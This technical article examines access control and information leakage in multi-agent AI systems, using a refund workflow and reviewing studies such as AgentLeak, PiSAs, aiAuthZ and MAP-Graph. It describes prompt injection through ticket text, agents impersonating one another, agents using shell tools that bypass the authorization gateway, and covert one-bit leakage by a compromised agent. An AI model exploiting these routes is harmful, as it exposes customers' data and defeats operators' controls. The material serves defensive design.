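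The observed totals exactly match what would happen if search returned the four fleet secrets to everyone and the four private secrets to no one. Each fleet secret would leak to the 18 agents in other fleets, making 4 × 18 = 72 leaks, and each private secret's owner would miss it, making 4 misses. The tenant key might explain this pattern, since the service can't recognise the owner of a private secret without an agent's identity. Margalit and colleagues instead attribute the misses to similarity ranking and conclude that search applied the fleet filter only partially. Checking their published event logs could settle the question. Neither explanation accounts for the filter working in the second experiment.

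The fleet filter was a poor basis for access control because the caller supplies it. In an example request on Glama, a directory of tools for agents, the agent states its own name and lists the fleets whose memories it wants. The same page advises giving each client its own agent credential in production.

Three of the study's five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw. They acknowledge this and say they would give an independent replication more weight than their own numbers. The paper reports the failures openly. The company's summary, MemClaw's *AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), is less candid. It presents the 0 of 80 as the leak rate between fleets and claims that search enforced the full access rule. The 72 leaks contradict that claim. The study covers only one tenant, so it didn't test whether one organisation can read another's data.

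### Binding an identity to each request

A read check depends on correctly identifying the agent making the request. If Researcher can call itself Payments, the 17 grants protect nothing. For agents with their own keys, MemClaw's gateway prevents this by replacing any agent name in the request's identity header with the name linked to that key in the gateway's records.

The lookup failure shows that this isn't enough, because the code behind the gateway also has to use the name. In the refund workflow, the engine should hold each agent's key outside the model's context, so that an injected instruction can't make one agent reveal its key to another.

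Kodathala's aiAuthZ verifies which person is behind an agent's action, and puts the check on a separate host. Each user has a secret key *K*. For each message *m*, the user's software computes the signature

σ = HMAC(*K*, (user, session, hash(*m*), nonce, time))

The *nonce* is a random value that can be used only once. The gateway rejects the message if the signature is wrong, the nonce has appeared before, or its timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. The first valid message ties the session to that user, and every later tool call must include the identifier of the latest valid message. A line in a document, such as "the owner approved this", therefore cannot change whose permissions apply.

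Kodathala compared three designs on nine incidents. Kodathala's own full system, aiAuthZ, blocked all nine, a policy that checked only the content of tool calls blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five incidents that only aiAuthZ blocked, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the competing designs for the test, so the results show more about what verified identity adds than about how the original products perform.

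The separate host prevents an agent from changing the rules or reading the keys, because the agent has no credentials for that machine. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent's requests go there. When Kodathala left the built-in file and shell tools of two agent programs switched on, the models used those tools and never called the gateway. The strongest proposed remedy is to keep all credentials on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't reach anything protected. For shared state, this means only the enforcement point has the database password.

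aiAuthZ checks tool calls by human users, so a team would have to adapt it for reads by agents. It would give each agent an identity of its own and check it against the read grants. The cost of a check seems small. Decisions took at most 0.03 milliseconds in the tests, while the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

### Filtering before or after ranking

A search can apply the policy before or after it ranks records. Suppose Researcher searches old tickets, receives at most five results, and may read 10% of the matches, which are spread randomly through the ranking. If the system takes the five best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, Researcher gets 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 results on average and has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of getting none. The system would have to fetch 50 candidates to find five permitted tickets on average.

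Filtering afterward can also leak information about the hidden records. If Researcher searches for "Dana Reyes fraud" and gets two results instead of the usual five, it can infer that three records it isn't allowed to see ranked in the top five. And if a language model does the ranking, it reads the forbidden records before the filter removes them.

Filtering first avoids these problems, but the index must store each record's access label and keep it up to date. If an administrator withdraws a grant and the index still has the old label, the search still returns the record. A second check on the final results catches this error and adds little work.

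Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a Microsoft system that filters first. AIM stores memories for many users and agents in one index. If *v* is a memory's label and *o* its owner, user *u* may read it when

*v* = public, or *v* = private and *o* = *u*

The index applies this rule before it looks for similar memories, so other users' private memories never become candidates. A language model then scores the candidates for relevance, and AIM combines this with a recency score. The recency score depends on the dates of the oldest and newest candidates, so filtering after scoring could let the dates of hidden memories change the order of visible ones.

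The index enforces whatever label a memory has, but a language model assigns the labels. Johnson and colleagues tested AIM's labeling on 672 synthetic interactions by 93 users, and it chose the right label in 89.5% to 96.0% of cases, depending on the model. If the model labels a private memory public, the filter works as designed and shows that memory to everyone. The published accuracy figures don't separate this error from the harmless one of labeling a public memory private.

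The benchmark includes 60 attempts to get at other users' data, but Johnson and colleagues report no leak rate for them. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because the prompt at the start of AIM's process also instructs the model to ignore these requests, so an attempt could fail without any query reaching the index. To test the filter, the researchers would have to send queries directly to the index. The paper also doesn't compare filtering before ranking with filtering afterward, so the case for AIM's design rests more on reasoning than on measurements.

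The refund workflow doesn't need a model to assign labels, because its policy is attached to property names. A search over old tickets would need model-assigned labels only for free text.

### "Forbidden" or "not found"?

When an agent requests something it may not read, the system can either deny access openly or report that the item doesn't exist. Since the fix, MemClaw has returned "not found" for forbidden lookups, so the caller doesn't learn whether the row exists. aiAuthZ returns the reason for a refusal, such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member`.

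| Reply | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "Forbidden", with the reason | The rule that blocked the request, and often that the record exists | An attacker learns what to try next |
| "Forbidden", without a reason | Often that the record exists | Developers need a log to find the cause |
| "Not found" | Nothing, if a missing record gets the same reply | The agent may conclude that there is no such record |

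The difference between "forbidden" and "not found" replies matters most when an attacker can guess identifiers. If Researcher asks for tickets 4472, 4473 and so on, and gets "forbidden" for some and "not found" for others, it learns which tickets exist. To prevent this, the system needs to send the same reply in both cases, in about the same time.

Hiding the existence of the refund state's ten properties achieves little, because every ticket has a card token. Returning "forbidden" is better for these properties, since agents invent fewer answers after an explicit refusal. "Not found" is better for other customers' tickets, or for a property such as `customer.fraud_flag`.

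### Testing every agent, property and path

The refund team can apply ArgusFleet's method to single properties. With 50 agent-property pairs and eight read paths, the full test has 400 probes. The table of needed reads permits 17 of the pairs and forbids 33. The team should take the expected results from that table, because a test based on the deployed policy would not catch a mistaken wildcard in that policy.

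1. Create a fictional ticket and put a different canary in each property. An order total could be an unusual amount, such as 8,417.63.
2. For each path, let each agent try to read each property with its own credential. An administrator's key would only repeat the 164 of 164 result.
3. Search everything the agent receives for the canary, including metadata and error messages.
4. Calculate the leak rate and the miss rate separately for each path.
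5. Repeat the test after any change to the policy, the state's structure or the code that reads it.

Some paths need preparation. For the cache, Payments has to read the ticket before Writer does, since an empty cache can't leak. For notifications, the agents must subscribe first, and the test should then update and delete each property in case an event contains its old value. For checkpoints, the team interrupts and resumes the workflow. Agents aren't supposed to read logs or checkpoints directly, so any canary that an agent obtains directly from either one is a leak, even for one of the 17 permitted pairs. The miss rate doesn't apply to these two paths.

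`refund.decision` can only be `approved` or `refused`, so it can't hold a canary. The team can instead run the same probe once with each value and compare what the agent receives. If the agent has no grant to read the field, any difference is a leak.

The results might look like this:

| Read path | Leaks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 0 of 33 | 0 of 17 |
| Search | 0 of 33 | 3 of 17 |
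| Change notifications | 33 of 33 | 0 of 17 |

Notifications clearly have no check. If the other paths leak nothing, the whole test finds 33 leaks in 298 forbidden probes: 33 probes on each of six paths, plus 50 each on the log and checkpoint paths, where all 50 pairs are forbidden. That overall rate of about 11% could be mistaken for an occasional error. The three misses in search may come from poor ranking instead of a missing grant, and a direct lookup of the same properties can show which.

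Each agent should also send requests under the names of the other four, which adds 20 probes per path. The system should either reject these requests or ignore the false name and return only what the real sender may read.

The whole test takes little compute because most of it needs no language model. The probes call the read paths directly. Only prompt assembly requires the team to build a prompt, and the team can inspect that prompt without sending it to a model. However, a search for canaries finds only exact copies. If Researcher can read `customer.email` by mistake and writes "the customer uses a work address" in its notes, the probe for Researcher finds the leak, but a probe of the notes doesn't.

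## Restricted information in messages, summaries and other derived data

An agent's summary or paraphrase can reveal restricted data even when the read policy is correct, and a canary test can miss it. This can happen in any run of the refund workflow. Researcher is allowed to read `order.history` and writes `research_notes`. Writer and Supervisor are allowed to read the notes, but neither has a grant for `order.history`. If the notes contain "Two refunds this year, both for baby monitors", both agents can read part of the order history even though every read passes its check.

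`research_notes`, `draft_reply` and `refund.decision` are *derived properties*, meaning that an agent produced their values from other properties. Together they account for 6 of the workflow's 17 needed reads. The draft also leaks restricted information, because Supervisor has no grant for `customer.name` but reviews a letter that begins "Dear Dana".

### How much leaks through messages and memory

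In the AgentLeak benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues had a coordinator agent delegate work to a second agent, and recorded the final output, the messages between the agents and their shared memory. They counted any of these channels as leaking if it contained a sensitive field the task didn't require, even in paraphrase. This definition is strict because it includes leaks in messages that nobody outside the system sees.

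Sensitive data leaked into shared memory in 46.7% of the 4,979 runs, more often than into final outputs but less often than into messages. The memory figure is probably the closest guide for agents that communicate through shared state. Messages leaked more than outputs with every model:

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
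| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

All five models date from 2024 and have newer successors.

Data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, and an audit of final outputs missed the leak in 41.7% of all runs. The audit therefore missed 41.7 ÷ 68.9 ≈ 61% of the runs with a leak, not 41.7% of violations as the paper claims.

The agents overshared during ordinary work about as often as under the strongest attacks. In the main experiment, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the overall rate of 68.8% to their attack scenarios. Messages did leak in only 28% to 35% of runs in a smaller sample without attacks, but the main experiment's figures contradict that explanation.

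Filters on the final output don't stop leaks in agents' messages and memory. In one test, such a filter removed 98% of the leaks in outputs and none in these internal channels. Pattern matching on the internal channels would also miss many leaks. Of 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of the diagnosis code.

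### Which agents can read one another's work

How far a leak spreads depends on which agents read which outputs. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document with personal details and had another try to collect them by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. Teams of four to six agents worked for up to ten rounds, and each agent saw only what its neighbours wrote. The researchers compared six arrangements, from a chain to a complete network in which every agent reads every other agent's output. They used 25 tasks with 104 personal details and ran each configuration three times.

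| Model, with six agents | Details recovered in a chain | In a complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.95% | 25.32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.45% | 18.70% |
| GPT-4o | 2.22% | 4.49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.08% | 4.27% |

Distance mattered even more in the chain. With Llama-3.1-70B, an attacker next to the agent at one end recovered 21.80% of the details, while an attacker at the other end recovered 1.28%.

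Liu and colleagues conclude that the broad pattern holds across models, but their results for GPT-4o-mini don't support this. The complete network was not the leakiest arrangement for that model at any team size, and most differences were small compared with the variation between repeats. All four models now have successors.

In a shared state, two agents are neighbours if one may read a property that the other writes. Withholding `research_notes` from Intake and Payments therefore keeps the network sparse, but it does not help Writer, which is Researcher's neighbour.

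Leakage also varied by type of data. With Llama-3.1-70B, times and places leaked most, while card numbers and similar identifiers almost never did. An order history is mostly dates and products, so it would probably leak easily.

### Do newer models withhold what a reader may not see?

A more capable model might write notes that omit whatever their readers shouldn't know. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 workplace scenarios. In each, a team of employees shares one system of agents, and every fact has a list of the people who may know it. Nobody attacks the system, and the agents can complete every task without breaking a rule.

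The table shows results for teams with one agent per employee, under a strong instruction to protect privacy. Each rate is the share of facts hidden from an employee that still reached that employee's agent in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Agents talk through a coordinator | Agents talk directly |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.9% | 17.1% |
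| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.8% | 11.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.6% | 13.1% |

Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.6-27B, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol now have newer versions. A newer version of Kimi leaked much less than an older one, but GPT-6 Astra leaked more than GPT-5.6 Sol when a coordinator relayed the messages. Small differences mean little, because human annotators agreed with the benchmark's lists of permitted readers in only 80.6% of cases.

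The models also withheld facts they should have shared. When agents talked directly, Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 67.5% of the facts the task required, compared with 98.7% when a single agent had access to everything.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at which inappropriate facts a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passes on. It almost never mentioned purely personal facts (0.2%), but it passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task needed, such as the medical appointment that makes someone unavailable at ten. Researcher would have the same problem with the baby monitors, because the product is part of the refund record it has to report.

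Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol leaked more when they were each given a private memory store and a shared one. The proportion of hidden facts that reached the wrong employee rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instruction. The agents sent fewer messages because they could find the data in memory.

### Labels that follow the data

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula addressed this problem in military computing in the 1970s with a model developed for the US Department of Defense. In the model, every program has a clearance and every document has a classification. A program may not read anything above its own level or write to anything below it. The write restriction stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into an unclassified file.

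The refund policy restricts reading but has no equivalent of the ban on writing down. If it had one, Researcher could not write notes for Writer at all, because Researcher reads data that Writer may not see.

*Labels* are less rigid. They let the agent write but keep track of where the result came from:

1. Each original property has a label that contains only its own name, so L(`order.history`) = {`order.history`}.
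2. When an agent runs, the engine records every property in its view.
3. Everything the agent writes gets the union of the labels of everything it read. If *X* is the set of properties in the view, a new value *y* has the label L(*y*) = ⋃ L(*x*), taken over all *x* in *X*.
4. Agent *a* may read a property only if it has a grant for that property and for every source in its label, so L(*y*) ⊆ *G*ₐ.

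The union covers the whole view because nobody can tell from a model's text which inputs shaped it. Even the note "nothing unusual" depends on the order history. Giving an agent more read access than it needs therefore adds to the labels on its output. If Researcher could read the whole state, the label on its notes would include the card token.

With its exact grants, Researcher reads four properties:

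| Source of `research_notes` | Agents with a grant |
|---|---|
| `goal` | Intake, Researcher, Writer, Supervisor |
| `ticket.text` | Intake, Researcher |
| `order.total` | Researcher, Payments |
| `order.history` | Researcher |

Researcher, which wrote the notes, is the only agent that appears in all four rows, so only it can read them, and Writer and Supervisor lose access. If the refund decision draws on the notes, it inherits their label, and Payments can't read it either. All six reads of derived properties fail, and the shop can't issue refunds.

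The labels show a contradiction already in the policy, which withholds the order history from Writer but gives Writer a summary that draws on it. The shop could either grant Writer and Supervisor access to the three missing sources or decide exactly which information from the notes may be shared.

### A checked release step

Bell and LaPadula's model allows exceptions for *trusted subjects*, programs that may write to a lower level once someone has shown them to be trustworthy. In the refund workflow, a short function can have this job. Researcher proposes a value for a new property, `research_finding`, and the function checks it:

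```python
ALLOWED = {"eligible", "not eligible"}

def release_finding(value):
    if value not in ALLOWED:
        raise ReleaseError("Unexpected finding")
    save("research_finding", value,
         label={"research_finding"})
```

The function rejects anything else, including "eligible, see baby monitors". An accepted finding gets a new label that omits the four sources. Zhou and Zhang use the term *declassification* for releasing restricted data under a policy. The policy has to specify the property, the permitted values and the agents that may receive them.

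Writer and Supervisor now read `research_finding` instead of the notes. `refund.decision` needs the same step, which is easy because it has only two possible values. The draft still contains the customer's name. Writer can begin with "Dear [name]", and the function that sends the email can fill in the name. Supervisor can then read the draft, and Writer no longer needs `customer.name`, so the needed reads drop from 17 to 16.

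Sharing less detail means that Writer can't mention the delivery date and Supervisor can't check Researcher's reasoning. If the shop wants that check, it needs a reviewer, human or AI, with grants for the sources.

A release step limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it. A finding with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, and *n* findings carry at most *n* log₂ *k*. One finding of "eligible" or "not eligible" therefore carries at most one bit. Replacing "not eligible" with seven fixed reasons for refusal, so that Writer can explain the decision, raises the maximum to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

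Even one bit can be sensitive. If the shop refuses customers with two earlier refunds in a year, Writer may infer from "not eligible" that this customer has had at least two. Repeated findings can reveal much more. A compromised Researcher could use ten one-bit findings to identify one product from a catalogue of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The function should therefore accept only one finding per ticket. Even then, the function can't prevent signals through timing, such as a finding that arrives unusually late.

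### Confidential data and untrustworthy data

The format check doesn't verify that a finding is true. A hidden instruction in `ticket.text` could make Researcher return "eligible" for a fraudulent claim, and the function would accept it. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar workflow that asks whether a draft has approval for external release and permits only "yes" or "no". The answer contains little information, but a "yes" can result in confidential data leaving the organisation, so the system must also check whether the answer's source has the authority to decide.

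A value's confidentiality determines who may read it, and its trustworthiness determines what it may influence. The order history is confidential but presumably reliable, since it comes from the shop's own records. The ticket may contain instructions from a stranger. `research_notes` inherits the order history's confidentiality and the ticket's uncertain trustworthiness, and the release step resolves only the confidentiality problem.

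Less trusted data can influence a protected decision only after a separate step called *endorsement*, such as the independent check on an approval before Payments acts. A system that tracks only one of the two properties can't enforce the other.

### How existing systems treat derived data

**Zep** combines the tags of all the data that contributed to an object. If a summary draws on finance and engineering records, its department tag is {finance, engineering}. Zep's rules then match tags in one of two ways:

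| Tags on the object | Rule allows finance, exact matching | Rule allows finance, subset matching |
|---|---|---|
| {finance} | visible | visible |
| {finance, engineering} | hidden | visible |
| {engineering} | hidden | hidden |
| none | hidden | hidden |

Exact matching is the default and the safer choice for a rule that allows access. Subset matching would show a finance agent a summary that contains engineering data.

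Neither mode expresses the condition that the agent must have permission for every source. An agent with access to both departments needs three exact rules, for {finance}, {engineering} and {finance, engineering}. An agent with access to *n* departments needs 2ⁿ − 1 rules, which is 1,023 for ten departments.

Subset matching is safer than exact matching for denials, because an exact rule that denies {restricted} misses a summary tagged {restricted, internal}. A team could therefore allow reads broadly and put one subset denial for each forbidden department in a separate policy set. Under Zep's published rules, this should hide every object with a forbidden source. However, the team would have to accept that untagged data and data from new departments are readable by default.

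**MAP-Graph** stores each record's permitted readers instead of its sources. When an agent writes a record, its permitted readers are the intersection of the reader lists of everything the agent retrieved or could see. This is the same rule in another form, and it also leaves only Researcher as a reader of `research_notes`. If the intersection is empty, only the writing agent keeps access. If none of the sources has a reader list, every agent in the task may read the result, so forgetting to restrict a source also exposes whatever agents derive from it.

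In *MAP-Graph*'s 2,700 synthetic tasks, the system blocked every unauthorized read that the researchers observed. A control version that had the same metadata but did not check a record's ancestors allowed 43.08% of unauthorized reads. The rate was the same for the researchers' adaptation of Collaborative Memory, a design that sorts records into private and shared tiers and filters them before ranking. Inherited restrictions probably explain much of the gap. The result is weaker evidence about Collaborative Memory itself, because the adaptation was not a full reimplementation. Each method ran only once, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an older generation.

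MAP-Graph also tracks trust, but as a score that lowers a record's rank. The score partly mixes trust with privacy, because a private source multiplies it by 0.45 even though private data may be perfectly accurate.

**cycgraph** tracks only trustworthiness. It marks the results of external tools as tainted, and when an agent reads tainted data, cycgraph marks the agent's output as derived from that data. By default, it only warns when tainted data influences the choice of the next step, but a strict mode blocks such use. The mark doesn't affect who may read the notes. Automatic marking starts only with tool results, so a customer's message that enters with the workflow's initial state would apparently go unmarked.

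**Fides and CaMeL** track data as the agent works. As Zhou and Zhang describe them, Fides carries confidentiality and integrity labels through the agent's entire loop, and trusted code around each tool assigns or passes on the labels. CaMeL separates planning from data processing. Its interpreter records which values each result depends on and checks policies when the agent calls a tool. Both systems can restrict what happens to data after a permitted read, provided the labels or policies describe the data correctly.

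| System | What a derived value inherits | What it controls | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Tags of all sources | Reads | Confidentiality |
| MAP-Graph | Readers common to all sources, plus a trust score | Reads, ranking and actions | Both |
| cycgraph | A taint mark | Choice of the next step | Trustworthiness |
| Fides | Two kinds of label | Data flow through the agent loop | Both |
| CaMeL | Dependencies on earlier values | Tool calls | Set by the policy |

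For the refund workflow, MAP-Graph's rule comes closest to what `research_notes` needs, though the shop would have to add the release step itself.

### Do labels accumulate until nobody can read anything?

A summary of summaries inherits all its parents' sources, and no source drops off a label automatically, so in a long-running system most labels might eventually name most of the data. If each source is open to a share *q* of the agents, independently of the others, a value with *k* sources is open to a share *q*ᵏ. With *q* at 80%, only about 11% of the agents can read a value with ten sources. The refund workflow got stuck after a single step.

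Designers can slow this growth by having the model read less in each call. One call could classify the ticket without seeing the order history, and another could check the history without seeing the ticket. Neither result would have all four sources in its label. Tracking individual values also helps. If ordinary code copies the order total into a new field, an interpreter like CaMeL's can record that the field depends only on the total. Text that a model writes can't be tracked this way, so it has to inherit the labels of everything in the model's context.

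When a label blocks a task, some systems look for another way to finish it. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, which plans around the restrictions from the start, and APPA, which continues blocked work through isolated branches and recovery under a policy.

Release steps are the most direct remedy because they replace a long label with a short one, but they can also undo the protection. If a team adds a release whenever an agent is denied access, it ends up with notes that every agent can read and a policy that only looks strict. The refund workflow needs only two releases, each with two possible values. A general assistant is harder to handle because nobody can set the format of an answer in advance for a question they didn't foresee.

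The measured effects on task completion are mixed. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed sensitive fields from messages and memory unless the channel's rules allowed them. Across 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In 50 other scenarios, completion was only 35% to 65% under a ban on all sharing of sensitive data. MAP-Graph completed 90.22% of the tasks that involved no restricted or poisoned data, slightly more than the 88.78% for a shared memory without restrictions.

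MAP-Graph's result doesn't answer the objection, because labels had little time to grow. The system cleared its memory after each task, and every task had a single round with four agents. A team with a long-lived memory should therefore check for the problem by recording how many agents can read each new entry. When only the writer can read an entry, the team has to choose between using a release step, granting further access and leaving the entry private.
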